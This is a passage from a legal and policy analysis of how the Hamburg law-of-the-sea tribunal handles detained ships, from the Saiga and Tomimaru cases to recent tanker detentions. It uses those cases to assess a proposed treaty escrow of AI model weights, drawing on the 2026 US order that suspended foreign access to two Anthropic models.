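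Guinea held the *Saiga* for 123 days. Only 21 of those days fell between the application and the judgment, the only stage with strict deadlines. The Tribunal's 2009 guidelines now deal with much of the problem when the Registrar holds the guarantee. A treaty on AI access could go further by including the full text of any guarantee or undertaking in an annex. A recipient state would then only have to sign it, and the provider state could not dispute the wording after losing the case.

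### The *Hoshinmaru*, and four ships that are harder to trace

The *Hoshinmaru* case shows how quickly a ship can be released when nobody disputes the security. The Tribunal ruled on 6 August 2007. The owner had sent the money by 15 August, and Russia received it on 16 August and released the ship the same day, according to ITLOS's *The "Hoshinmaru" Case (Japan v. Russian Federation)* (2007). The ship left Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky with its master and crew at 6.40 that evening, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Japan Filed Applications at the International Tribunal* (2007). Nearly all of the ten days between judgment and release were therefore spent getting the payment to Russia.

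The form of payment probably helped, because the owner transferred cash to an account the Russian side had chosen and there was no guarantee for lawyers to interpret. The two governments also had a working relationship to protect, because they had managed fisheries together under agreements from 1984 and 1985.

The judges also ordered the release of the *Camouco*, the *Monte Confurco*, the *Volga* and the *Juno Trader*. The Tribunal's pages on the first two cases list the main dates only up to the judgment, and its records are equally unclear about when, or whether, the other two sailed. These gaps do not show that the detaining states disobeyed, because their duty to release a ship begins only when someone posts the bond. An owner may decide that an old boat, or one that a local court is likely to confiscate, is not worth the money.

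None of these states is known to have openly rejected a release order, but only two of the six releases have clear dates, and one of those came almost three months after the judgment. There is strong evidence that the procedure produces quick rulings, but much less that it gets ships out of port quickly.

### How the judges work so fast, and what it costs

The court is fast mainly because it already exists. In the *Saiga*, *Camouco* and *Monte Confurco* cases, its president set the hearing dates on the day the application arrived. Arbitration starts much more slowly. Saint Vincent began its arbitration against Guinea on 22 December 1997 and named an arbitrator straight away, but two weeks later there was still no arbitral tribunal to hear the case.

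The fixed timetable also saves time because the two sides do not have to negotiate one. In the second *Saiga* case, the parties agreed on a schedule for written and oral argument and attached it to their agreement to move the dispute to the tribunal in Hamburg. A prompt release case needs no such agreement, and a detaining state that wants to delay has few procedural steps to contest.

The third advantage is a small record. The judges have two written statements and their attachments, a few witnesses at most, and usually two days of argument. They hold their first deliberations before the hearing, so they can decide in advance what to ask. They can work like this only because the question is narrow. The hearing in the first *Saiga* case, for example, took only two afternoons, which would not have been enough time to examine whether Guinean officers had used excessive force.

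But some facts that matter to release are in dispute, and the deadline limits how far the judges can investigate them. In a commentary on the two Japanese cases, Cogliati-Bantz (2009) makes this point about the seriousness of the alleged offence, which affects the bond. In *Monte Confurco*, the judges had to consider how much of the catch had come from French waters, and they published their view ten days after the hearing. Judge Mensah warned at the time that parts of the judgment came "perilously close" to entering into the merits. In his view, the judges should examine the facts only as far as strictly necessary to decide whether the detaining state's demands are reasonable.

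The *Saiga* case shows that a quick hearing can miss doubts about a ship's nationality. The ship's provisional registration in Saint Vincent had expired before the arrest, and Saint Vincent issued a permanent certificate only about two months after the expiry. In 1997 the Tribunal accepted Saint Vincent as the flag state without addressing this possible gap. In the merits case, Judge Warioba accused Saint Vincent of misleading the Tribunal by promising a valid certificate during the release proceedings and failing to produce it. Mensah, who had presided over the first case, also concluded that the ship had not had Saint Vincent's nationality at the time, but he still thought the second case should go ahead.

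The majority in 1999 disagreed with them, partly because Saint Vincent had always acted as the flag state and Guinea had not questioned this when it seized the ship's papers. Even so, the tribunal did not properly examine the ship's registration until the second case, though the issue might have ended the first. Doubts about registration did end the *Grand Prince* case.

The pressure is also greater on the detaining state, because the flag state can choose when to file and the owner's lawyers may have worked on the case for months by then. In the *Camouco* case, Panama took more than three months to apply, and France had eight days to prepare its response. The 2001 amendment made this somewhat easier, but detaining states still seem to need all the time available. Russia's responses in the *Hoshinmaru* and *Tomimaru* cases are dated 15 and 17 July 2007, each four days before the hearing in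 that case opened.

A well-organised detaining state can still assemble its defence while the ship is on its way to port. Guinea was at a disadvantage because it was the respondent in the Tribunal's first case and its lawyer had to take instructions from a government on another continent. The judges gave Guinea six more days, gave up four of their own days to do so, and still finished on time.

A provider state in a dispute over AI access would face similar pressure and would probably ask for similar postponements. The treaty could reduce the problem by requiring the provider to give written reasons on the day it cuts off access. The provider would then have set out its defence before the recipient filed, so the judges would have less reason to delay the hearing.

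## How cases were defeated by confiscation, and what states have used since 2007

On 6 August 2007, the Tribunal set a bond for the Japanese boat *Hoshinmaru* but made no order for a second Japanese boat, the trawler *Tomimaru*. Russian courts had already confiscated the *Tomimaru*, and the judges held that this left nothing to decide. The Tribunal has not given a prompt release judgment since. Flag states have mostly asked it for provisional measures instead, with widely varying results.

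### The *Tomimaru*

The *Tomimaru* had a Russian licence to catch 1,163 tonnes of walleye pollack and 18 tonnes of herring in the western Bering Sea. Russian officers boarded it on 31 October 2006 and found 5.5 tonnes of unaccounted-for pollack. A fuller inspection a week later found at least 20 tonnes of unrecorded pollack and about 30 tonnes of species it was forbidden to catch, mostly halibut. Prosecutors eventually put the illegal catch at 62 tonnes and the damage at 8.8 million roubles, or about $345,000, according to ITLOS's *The "Tomimaru" Case* (2007).

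Russia opened a criminal case against the trawler's master and an administrative case against its owner. The administrative case could end in confiscation. On 12 December the prosecutor in the criminal case told the owner that it could have the trawler back once it paid 8.8 million roubles. The owner asked for a bond in the administrative case too, but on 19 December the city court in Petropavlovsk-Kamchatsky refused because the administrative code did not allow the release of property against a bond. The owner never paid the 8.8 million roubles, probably because the ship might still have been held in the administrative case.

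On 28 December, 58 days after the boarding, the city court fined the owner 2.9 million roubles and confiscated the ship. A higher court upheld the decision on 24 January 2007, and in April a federal agency entered the *Tomimaru* in the register of state property. The owner had meanwhile asked Russia's Supreme Court for a supervisory review. According to Russia, this was not an appeal and did not suspend the confiscation. Japanese diplomats sent nine notes and letters asking for the ship's release, but Japan did not apply to the Tribunal until July.

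Russia argued that its courts had finished with the case and that the Tribunal could not reopen it. Japan replied that the confiscation was not final while the Supreme Court could still annul it, and that prompt release would "lose all practical meaning" if confiscation could stop a case.

The hearing ended on 23 July. Three days later Russia told the judges that its Supreme Court had dismissed the owner's complaint. Japan then stopped arguing that the confiscation was not final, and asked the judges to at least address the points of principle. The judges held unanimously that the application no longer had any object. In their view, an order to release the ship would have contradicted the final decision of the Russian courts and intruded on matters that Article 292 leaves to those courts.

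In the *Tomimaru* case, the judges agreed with Japan that confiscation changes a ship's owner but does not automatically change its flag, so a flag state can still apply for release after a confiscation. The *Grand Prince* case had failed over nationality, but *Tomimaru* failed even though nobody disputed that Japan was the flag state.

### Limits on confiscation

The Tribunal had faced a similar argument in 2004, when Guinea-Bissau claimed to own the *Juno Trader* because nobody had paid the fine in time. A court in Bissau had suspended that measure, so the judges found no definitive change in the ship's nationality and ordered its release. They also wrote that the duty of prompt release includes elementary considerations of humanity and due process of law.

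To address this concern, ITLOS set conditions on confiscation in the *Tomimaru* judgment. A state should not confiscate a ship in a way that keeps the owner from using local remedies or the flag state from applying for prompt release. The proceedings must meet international standards of due process, and a confiscation decided in "unjustified haste" would jeopardise the operation of Article 292. The Tribunal can hear an application while the case is before the local courts, even if one of them has already ordered confiscation. The owner and the flag state must act within a reasonable time.

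The judges did not have to apply the conditions to Russia, because Japan had not alleged that the proceedings breached due process or blocked its remedies. A 58-day confiscation might have been too hasty, but no one asked the judges to rule on that.

Japan's delay probably hurt its case more than Russia's speed did. The Tribunal had held in the first *Saiga* case that a state can breach its duty if its law does not provide for a bond, and on 19 December 2006 a Russian court had said in writing that Russia's administrative code did not provide for one. If Japan had applied the next day, the Tribunal, under its deadlines, would have ruled around 19 January, a few days before the Russian appeal ruling.

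Japan's objection is still serious. Under the *Tomimaru* judgment, the detaining state's courts decide when a confiscation becomes final, and they can do so even after the hearing in Hamburg. The owner's complaint had been with the Supreme Court since late March, and the court dismissed it within three weeks of Japan's application. Nothing in the judgment suggests that the timing was deliberate, but a government that expects to lose at the tribunal now has a reason to hurry its own courts.

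The judges could have assessed the confiscation as it stood on the day Japan applied. Russia would have lost little, because a bond for the ship's full value could have replaced the ship. The argument against this is that a bond secures a penalty that is still undecided, and Russia's courts had decided the penalty by August. That argument is persuasive when a confiscation is final before the flag state applies, but much less so when it becomes final during the case.

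An owner can still have a confiscation reviewed in an ordinary case, but this takes years. In August 2009 Guinea-Bissau arrested the *Virginia G*, a Panamanian tanker that had been refuelling fishing boats, and confiscated it within a week. It released the ship more than a year later. Panama brought a case on the merits instead of applying for prompt release. In April 2014 the Tribunal ruled that coastal states may regulate the refuelling of foreign fishing boats in their zones, a question it had left open in both *Saiga* cases. It also held that confiscating the *Virginia G* had breached the Convention.

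A provider state could try something similar with escrowed weights, for example by passing a law that makes the custodian's copy state property. The treaty could prevent this by requiring the judges to assess the claim as of the date of the cutoff, and by stating that nothing the provider does later can end the case.

### The *Heroic Idun*

Flag states have made only one application for prompt release since 2007, for the *Heroic Idun*, the oil tanker in the long merits case discussed earlier. In August 2022 the tanker arrived to load crude oil at a Nigerian offshore terminal, but the paperwork was not ready. On the evening of 8 August a small craft approached with its tracking system switched off. The master feared an attack and moved further out to sea, according to *ITLOS Ruling* (Smith, 2026), but the craft was a Nigerian navy vessel.

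Nigeria asked Equatorial Guinea to track and arrest the tanker, saying it had entered Nigerian waters to load oil without approval. On 12 August an Equatorial Guinean naval vessel found it drifting in the economic zone of a third country, São Tomé and Príncipe. The navy announced it had "orders to shoot" if it saw anything suspicious, and made the tanker follow it to the port of Luba. Part of the crew went to a detention facility in the capital, Malabo, while the rest stayed aboard, according to ITLOS's *The M/T "Heroic Idun" (No. 2) Case* (2026).

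On 23 September the authorities fined the master about €2 million for entering Equatorial Guinea's economic zone without permission and for not displaying a physical flag. The owners paid on 4 October, but Equatorial Guinea kept the ship. In November the Marshall Islands applied to the Tribunal for the ship's release. A few days later, on 11 November, Equatorial Guinea handed the ship and crew over to Nigeria. The Marshall Islands then withdrew the application because Equatorial Guinea no longer held the ship. Nigeria held the tanker and its crew for another 197 days, until 27 May 2023.

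Equatorial Guinea's handover of the tanker to Nigeria ended the case even faster than a confiscation would have. Article 292 does not require a detaining state to keep the ship where it is while an application is pending. The Marshall Islands might have lost anyway, because Equatorial Guinea had not detained the tanker over fishing or pollution. A new application against Nigeria, which is also a party to the Convention, would have faced the same problem.

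The five-judge special chamber ruled on the merits on 27 May 2026, exactly three years after Nigeria released the ship. Equatorial Guinea said it had been suppressing piracy. The chamber answered that piracy means acts by one private ship against another, and that Nigeria's messages described no such act. In the roughly 60 hours between the request and the interception, Equatorial Guinea had made no inquiries about what the tanker was doing. The judges unanimously found the interception and the fine unlawful. By 4 votes to 1, they found that the treatment of the crew, including the forced transfer to Nigeria, had also violated the Marshall Islands' rights.

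The chamber ruled against the Marshall Islands on notification, finding no general duty to tell a flag state about enforcement measures against its ship. Article 73 requires this notice after fisheries arrests, but after other arrests a flag state may have to rely on the shipowner for the news, which could slow its response.

The chamber awarded the following sums, plus interest:

| Loss | Award |
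|---|---|
| Fine on the master | €2,000,132 |
| Loss of hire | $5,900,000 |
| Non-material harm to the crew | $4,186,000 |
| Fuel | $939,335 |
| Drydocking and repairs | $300,000 |
| Local representatives and medical costs | $276,297 |
| Additional crew pay | $265,973 |
| Sending the crew home and replacing them | $100,000 |
| Agency and port fees | $75,296 |
| Higher war risk insurance | $54,000 |
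| Travel | $5,683 |

The dollar items add up to about $12.1 million, the highest award the Tribunal has ever made, according to Reed Smith's *Landmark ITLOS judgment in the M/T Heroic Idun (No. 2) case*, a law firm's commentary. The lost hire alone comes to about $64,000 a day for the 92 days in Equatorial Guinea. But the chamber compensated only for damage that Equatorial Guinea's conduct directly caused, so the award largely leaves out the much longer detention in Nigeria.

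A large award may deter other states from doing the same, but it did nothing for the crew while they were in detention.

### Interim orders as a substitute

Article 290(5) of the Convention covers provisional measures in the period before an arbitral tribunal exists. A state first starts an arbitration and asks the other side for provisional measures. If the two sides have not agreed on another court within two weeks of that request, the state can go to the Tribunal in Hamburg. Once the arbitrators are in place, they can change or cancel the Tribunal's order.

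The judges first take a preliminary, or prima facie, view of whether the arbitrators would have jurisdiction. The rights the applicant claims must also be at least plausible. The situation must be urgent, meaning there is a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable harm to those rights before the arbitrators can act. ITLOS's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) sets out much the same test under Article 290(1), which the Tribunal applies when the main dispute is already before it.

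A flag state applying under Article 292 does not have to prove urgency or irreparable harm, but in practice the article covers only fisheries and pollution arrests. Provisional measures can protect any right under the Convention. They also suit the low standard of proof that caused so much trouble in the first *Saiga* case. But to request them, the flag state has to begin a full case on the merits, which brings cost and political friction.

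The judges also have more freedom over the terms of release. In the *Volga* case they had held that Article 73 allows only financial conditions. But in July 2019 they ordered Nigeria to release the Swiss-flagged tanker *San Padre Pio* against a $14 million bond and a binding undertaking from Switzerland to ensure that the master and three officers would return for trial if the arbitrators upheld the arrest. A provider state would probably want similar undertakings from a recipient of model weights. Despite the order, the tanker did not leave Nigeria until late 2021, after the two governments had settled.

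### Four detentions, from request to release

The table shows how four other requests turned out. Under its Rules, the Tribunal must hear such requests as early as possible, but unlike a prompt release judgment, the order has no deadline.

| Ship | Request | Order | Request to order | Result | Actual release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ARA Libertad* | 14 Nov 2012 | 15 Dec 2012 | 31 days | Unconditional release | 19 Dec 2012 |
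| *Arctic Sunrise* | 21 Oct 2013 | 22 Nov 2013 | 32 days | Release against €3.6 million | Ship: 6 June 2014 |
| Three Ukrainian naval vessels | 16 Apr 2019 | 25 May 2019 | 39 days | Release without a bond | Crew: 7 Sept 2019; ships: 18 Nov 2019 |
| *Zheng He* | 7 June 2024 | 27 July 2024 | 50 days | Refused | 13 Mar 2026, after a settlement |

In October 2012, a Ghanaian court ordered the detention of the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship visiting the port of Tema. An investment fund had requested the order because it held defaulted Argentine bonds. Argentina argued that a warship is immune from such claims. The Tribunal unanimously ordered Ghana to release the ship immediately and without conditions, and it sailed four days later. Ghana probably released it quickly partly because the claim belonged to a private creditor, so the government lost little by complying.

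Russia had much more at stake with the *Arctic Sunrise*, a Greenpeace ship flying the Dutch flag. Its forces seized the ship and the 30 people aboard in September 2013, after activists had tried to climb an Arctic oil platform. When the Netherlands began an arbitration, Russia said it had opted out of disputes over law enforcement and would not take part. The tribunal in Hamburg held its hearing without Russia and took the preliminary view that the opt-out covered only enforcement connected with fisheries and marine research. It ordered Russia, by 19 votes to 2, to release the ship and everyone aboard against a guarantee of €3.6 million.

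Russian courts had begun granting the detainees bail a few days before the order. The foreigners among them went home in late December, after the Russian parliament passed an amnesty. Russia did not lift its seizure of the ship until 6 June 2014, 196 days after the order, and the ship left Murmansk that August. In 2015 the arbitrators found that Russia had failed to comply with the Tribunal's order.

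Russia also refused to attend the hearing about the three Ukrainian vessels, which it had seized with 24 crew near the Kerch Strait in November 2018. This time it sent the judges a memorandum arguing that the incident was a military activity and so exempt from compulsory settlement. The judges thought it looked more like law enforcement, and by 19 votes to 1 they ordered Russia to return the ships and crew. The crew went home in a prisoner exchange 105 days after the order, and Russia returned the ships after 177 days. The arbitration on the merits is still open, and ITLOS's *Press Releases 2026* (2026) lists the appointment of new arbitrators in February and July.

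Russia's absence did not stop the judges from ruling or noticeably slow them down. Russia kept the ships for about six months after each order, and released the people through its own amnesty and an exchange with Ukraine. The orders may have added to the pressure on Russia, but the dates do not show that they caused the releases.

The case of the *Zheng He*, a Luxembourg-flagged dredger, shows how the urgency test can work against a flag state. The ship docked in Tampico, on Mexico's Gulf coast, in October 2023 for what its agent said would be three to four weeks of provisioning and crew changes. Mexican authorities inspected and detained it on 1 November, contending that nobody had produced papers proving its legal importation, according to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case reports. Mexico said the owner owed about $96 million in customs duties, Courthouse News reported.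 Because this was a customs dispute, Article 73 did not apply.

Luxembourg began a case on the merits on 4 June 2024 and asked for provisional measures three days later, as ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Its Order in the "Zheng He" Case* (2024) records. Since the main case was already before the Tribunal, the request came under Article 290(1). The judges refused the request because they saw no real and imminent risk of irreparable harm. By then Mexico had held the *Zheng He* for almost nine months.

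Judges can easily regard such a detention as costly but not irreparable, since a court can later award the owner money. Under Article 292, whether the harm was irreparable would not have mattered. The two governments reached an understanding in October 2025, according to ITLOS's *The "Zheng He" Case* (2026). Withers, the law firm that represented Mexico, reports that the dredger left Tampico on 13 March 2026, more than 28 months after the detention began.

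If an AI treaty required proof of irreparable harm, a provider state could similarly argue that a cutoff only costs money, or that the recipient could switch to a weaker model in the meantime. Article 292 is the better template because it requires only a breach of the promise.

### Three requests in 2026

The Tribunal's most recent orders concerned seabed mining rather than detained ships, but they show how fast it works now. On 5 June 2026 two mining companies, one sponsored by Nauru and the other by Tonga, brought cases against the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-seabed mining. They wanted to suspend an inquiry into whether they had broken their exploration contracts. A chamber of the Tribunal heard the cases on 2 and 3 July and issued its orders on 18 July, 43 days after the filings.

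In the Nauru case the Authority promised to treat the company fairly. The judges noted the promise but found that it did not fully address the company's concerns. They let the inquiry continue and ordered the Authority to follow due process and explain its questions. According to ITLOS, both sides had to report on their compliance by 31 August. A similar duty would have been useful after the first *Saiga* judgment.

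The Tribunal took 46 days to rule on Argentina's request against the United Kingdom to halt Sea Lion, a British-backed oil project north of the Falkland Islands. Argentina filed on 13 October, the judges heard both sides on 10 and 11 November, and they rejected the request by 18 votes to 3 on 28 November. MercoPress' *Law of the sea tribunal rejects Argentina's bid to halt Sea Lion* (2026) explains that the judges could not rule on the claims about coastal rights without first deciding which country owns the islands, which the Convention gives them no power to do. The arbitration can still go ahead, and Lowy Institute's *Sea Lion*, a commentary on the ruling, suggests that Argentina could reframe its case to avoid the question of territory.

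Argentina did get British assurances, recorded by the Tribunal, that drilling would not start before 21 March 2027 or extraction before March 2028. Argentina had also asked the president of the Tribunal to protect its position until the ruling. On 28 October the president called on both governments to avoid any steps that might hinder an eventual order, according to ITLOS's *Case Concerning Hydrocarbon Exploitation in the South-West Atlantic Ocean* (2026).

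The president can make such a call at any point after a request for provisional measures. Its legal force is uncertain, but in July the Seabed Authority took one seriously enough to ask the judges to withdraw it by nine o'clock on a particular Monday morning. The prompt release rules don't provide for such a call, which might have discouraged Equatorial Guinea from giving away the *Heroic Idun*. A treaty on escrowed weights could go further and automatically bar the provider and the custodian from moving, altering or deleting the deposited copy once a claim arrived.

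### The tanker detentions of 2025 and 2026

European states have recently detained or boarded several tankers from the "shadow fleet", a loose group of ships that carry sanctioned oil, often under false or doubtful flags. No flag state appears to have used Article 292 for any of them. The Tribunal's case numbers are good evidence for this. The *Zheng He* case, from June 2024, is number 33, and Argentina's is number 37. The three between them are the two seabed disputes and a boundary case between Ghana and Togo, all of which appear in ITLOS's *President Heidar Reports to the Meeting of States Parties to the Convention* (2026).

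Some of these detained ships had no flag state to apply for their release. France held the *DF Peak* in Réunion for six weeks before releasing it in November 2026 with a fine of about $1 million. The headline of The Maritime Executive's *France Releases Stateless Tanker DF Peak After $1M Fine* (2026) describes the ship as stateless. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) reports that the European Union's naval force boarded another tanker, the *Soufia1*, in the Arabian Sea and released it after confirming that it had no nationality.

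Sweden held the *Sea Owl 1* at anchor for nearly seven months and cleared it to leave in October 2026, after the authorities confirmed that its registration was now legitimate (Schuler, 2026, *Sweden Releases Sanctioned Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker After Seven-Month Detention*). After the *Grand Prince* judgment, it would have been very difficult to win the release of a ship with a doubtful flag at the tribunal in Hamburg.

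A valid flag would not have been enough either, because states usually detain these tankers over sanctions or false papers, and the Convention's rules on release against a bond cover neither ground. Owners have therefore turned to local courts. The Maritime Executive's *Legal Battle for Germany to Sell Oil from Detained Shadow Tanker* describes a continuing fight in Germany over the tanker *Eventin* and its cargo. Other cases are shorter. France detained the captain of another tanker, the *Tagor*, for only 24 hours after stopping the ship on 31 May 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *France Releases Captain of Shadow Fleet Tanker After 24-Hour Detention*.

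### Why flag states stopped applying

States now often give reasons for detaining ships that Article 73 does not cover, which explains much of the shift to provisional measures. The ships in the later cases include a warship, a protest ship, three naval vessels, a dredger and several tankers. Of the detentions that states have disputed at the Tribunal since 2007, only the *Virginia G* clearly fell under fisheries law. But the limits of Article 73 do not explain why applications for fishing boats stopped too, since coastal states still arrest them.

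Confiscation may partly explain the lack of applications. After the *Tomimaru* judgment, an owner who spends months in the local courts risks losing the chance to apply for prompt release. Some laws leave even less time. Australian courts confirmed in litigation over the *Volga* that forfeiture under Australian law takes effect automatically at the moment of the offence. But *Tomimaru* also left the Tribunal free to hear a case while local proceedings continue, so a flag state that applies within a few weeks should still be able to win. Confiscation therefore explains why late applications fail better than it explains why nobody makes early ones.

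A more encouraging explanation would be that bonds are lower and cases settle. If the Tribunal's rulings have led states to ask for less, owners can pay, and a credible threat to apply to the Tribunal may settle the remaining cases. This is hard to check because nobody seems to publish a systematic record of the bonds that local courts set. The *Monte Confurco* case suggests that local courts do not always follow the Tribunal. The *Heroic Idun* application did not lead to a settlement in any useful sense, since the crew went from one detention to another.

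Flag states may also have become less willing to let owners bring cases in their name. Since 2010 the European Union has been able to ban fish imports from countries that fail to control their fleets, and in 2014 it banned imports from Belize, the flag state in the *Grand Prince* case. A government facing that threat has good reason not to defend a suspected poacher before the tribunal, even if the owner pays for the lawyers.

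It is unclear from the evidence how much each of these causes contributed. The mismatch with Article 73 is the best documented, and the one treaty drafters can do most to address. Article 292 depends on release duties that states wrote for fishing and pollution cases, and it has been of little use for customs, sanctions or piracy arrests. A treaty on AI access that listed the kinds of cutoff its negotiators had already seen could become obsolete in the same way, and probably sooner.

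## How escrowed model weights differ from a detained ship

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, and the company shut both models down worldwide. The episode is the best available guide to the disputes an escrow would have to settle, even though no treaty had promised anyone access and no custodian held a copy of the weights. It suggests that the roles in a prompt release case would apply fairly well to AI, but that the bond would not.

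### Nineteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and went only to vetted organisations that use it to find weaknesses in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* offered places to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they first met Anthropic's security requirements.

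The order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), gives two legal grounds for the Commerce Department's licence requirement. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate rule lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department imposed the requirement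 through an "is-informed" letter, which binds a single company at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order's legal basis was open to challenge because the department had advised, in three opinions between 2009 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued to have the order set aside.

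European governments could do little except complain. A European Commission spokesperson said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, made a similar point (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026). The EU also took its case to the White House, because Anthropic had no power to restore the service.

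On 26 June the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which cites a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Mythos 5 at first returned only to approved American organisations (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

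ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, probably did not have access to Mythos 5 when the order came, though several accounts say the order took it away. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety* dates the agency's access from 2 June, but an ENISA source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* said access was not yet confirmed, and ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating terms. ENISA was testing the model only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. NATO and other European partners seem to have lost access they already had. Under a treaty, NATO's members might have had a claim, but ENISA had only an unfinished offer, so it had no promise to enforce.

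A procedure copied from Article 292 would have been too slow to help with Fable 5. The service was unavailable for 19 days, and the Tribunal's fastest prompt release judgments took 21 days from filing. If a recipient state had waited ten days to agree on a forum and then received a judgment as quickly as Saint Vincent did in the *Saiga* case, it would have won on 13 July, 12 days after the service came back. A ruling that took a month would have been useful only for Mythos 5, which European partners went without for longer.

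People also disagreed about what had happened. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) treated the order as a step towards normalizing cutoffs of foreign services. The law professor Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argued that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe, whether or not the security concern was sound. Christakis is probably right about the motive, because American users lost the models too. But a European hospital would have lost the service whatever the motive, so a release trigger should depend on loss of access, not on intent.

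### What others have proposed

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One speculative answer is for the United States to deposit money, other assets or AI chips with a third party, and forfeit them if it breaks its word. Forfeiting the deposit would punish a broken promise, whereas releasing escrowed weights would replace what the recipient had lost. Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with their proposal, which look rather different when the deposit is a set of weights.

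The first question is when to return the deposit. If the United States gets its assets back on a fixed date, it can wait until then and break the promise the next day. Patell and Guest suggest keeping American chips abroad indefinitely while letting the United States use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them after a breach. Weights are easier to leave on deposit because a provider keeps the original and can leave a copy in escrow for years without losing the use of anything.

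The second difficulty is the size of the deposit, because one large enough to deter an aggressive government is politically impossible. A sum that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. A weight escrow avoids pricing the deposit, but the same problem applies to any security the recipient posts.

The third difference is the risk of theft. A country with powerful AI might take its deposit back by force, and Patell and Guest suggest that the holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed an attack. This would not work well for weights. Deleting them would keep them from a thief, but it would also let the provider state cancel the escrow just by attacking the custodian.

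In this scheme, whoever controls the deposit would in effect decide whether the United States had broken its promise. Patell and Guest also compare automatic penalties to the "snapback" in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Under that agreement, a participant could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A weight escrow could similarly release the weights after a fixed period unless a tribunal ruled against the recipient, so the provider would gain nothing from delay. But Patell and Guest warn that an automatic mechanism with no override could produce disastrous false positives. A false alarm would be worse with weights than with sanctions, which governments can lift again.

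*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes AI chips with an added security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove how someone had used the chip, or block uses that an agreement forbids. In principle, a recipient could run an escrowed model on such chips without being able to copy it. An international body would approve the design, oversee production and keep a register of chips and data centres. Two blocs that did not trust each other could each supply a security processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors disagreed.

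*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a related idea in which parties to an agreement hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any of them can halt development by withholding its key. That suits a treaty to limit AI, which aims to make stopping easy. It would defeat an escrow, because a provider state that had just cut off access would also withhold its key. A neutral custodian would have to hold the keys, and someone would still have to tell that custodian when a recipient was entitled to use the model.

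The case for holding weights instead of relying on a better contract comes from writers on national dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that a government can withdraw any model that customers use over the internet, at any time and usually without a contractual remedy. The supplier can't prevent this, because the law requires it to comply. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, along with national control over inference, which means running a trained model on one's own computers. Escrow would connect the two by giving the recipient a model to run if the guarantee is broken. But negotiating a guarantee does not by itself create a court to enforce it.

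Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized economies to pool their resources and build their own frontier models. Members would then not need to sue a foreign provider for access. The main obstacle is a lack of computing power. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth of America's working AI computing power, and they expect a large gap to remain through 2030. Escrow would be cheaper and could start sooner, but the provider would still control every later model.

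### Who would play which part

Most of the roles in a prompt release case have a counterpart in a weight escrow, as the table shows.

| Ship case | Weight escrow | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Flag state | Recipient state | It claims for its own hospitals and agencies, often with more at stake than a flag state has in a foreign owner's boat |
| Detaining state | Provider state | It acts through a private developer |
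| Detained ship | Access to the model | The recipient never owned the model |
| Bond | The recipient's security and undertakings | Money covers little of the possible harm |
| Registrar | Custodian | The Registrar holds the money, and the custodian holds the thing the claimant wants |
| Local prosecution | A slower case about whether the cutoff was justified | Nobody has accused the recipient of an offence |

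The biggest improvement on the law of the sea is that a neutral custodian holds the weights. After the first *Saiga* judgment, Guinea kept the tanker for 86 days because the ship was in its port and nobody else could release it. Equatorial Guinea ended the *Heroic Idun* case by giving the ship to Nigeria. A provider state could not hold back or give away weights that the custodian already had. The custodian could carry out the order the day it arrived.

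The comparison starts to fail on ownership. When a court frees a ship, the owner gets back its own property. The law of the sea has no close equivalent to the developer, a private company whose most valuable asset would pass to someone else because of what its government did. A release of weights would also give the recipient more than it had lost. Before the cutoff, a European user of Fable 5 could send the model questions and receive answers, but anyone with the weights could also alter the model, study how it works or pass it on to others.

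### A copy cannot be called back

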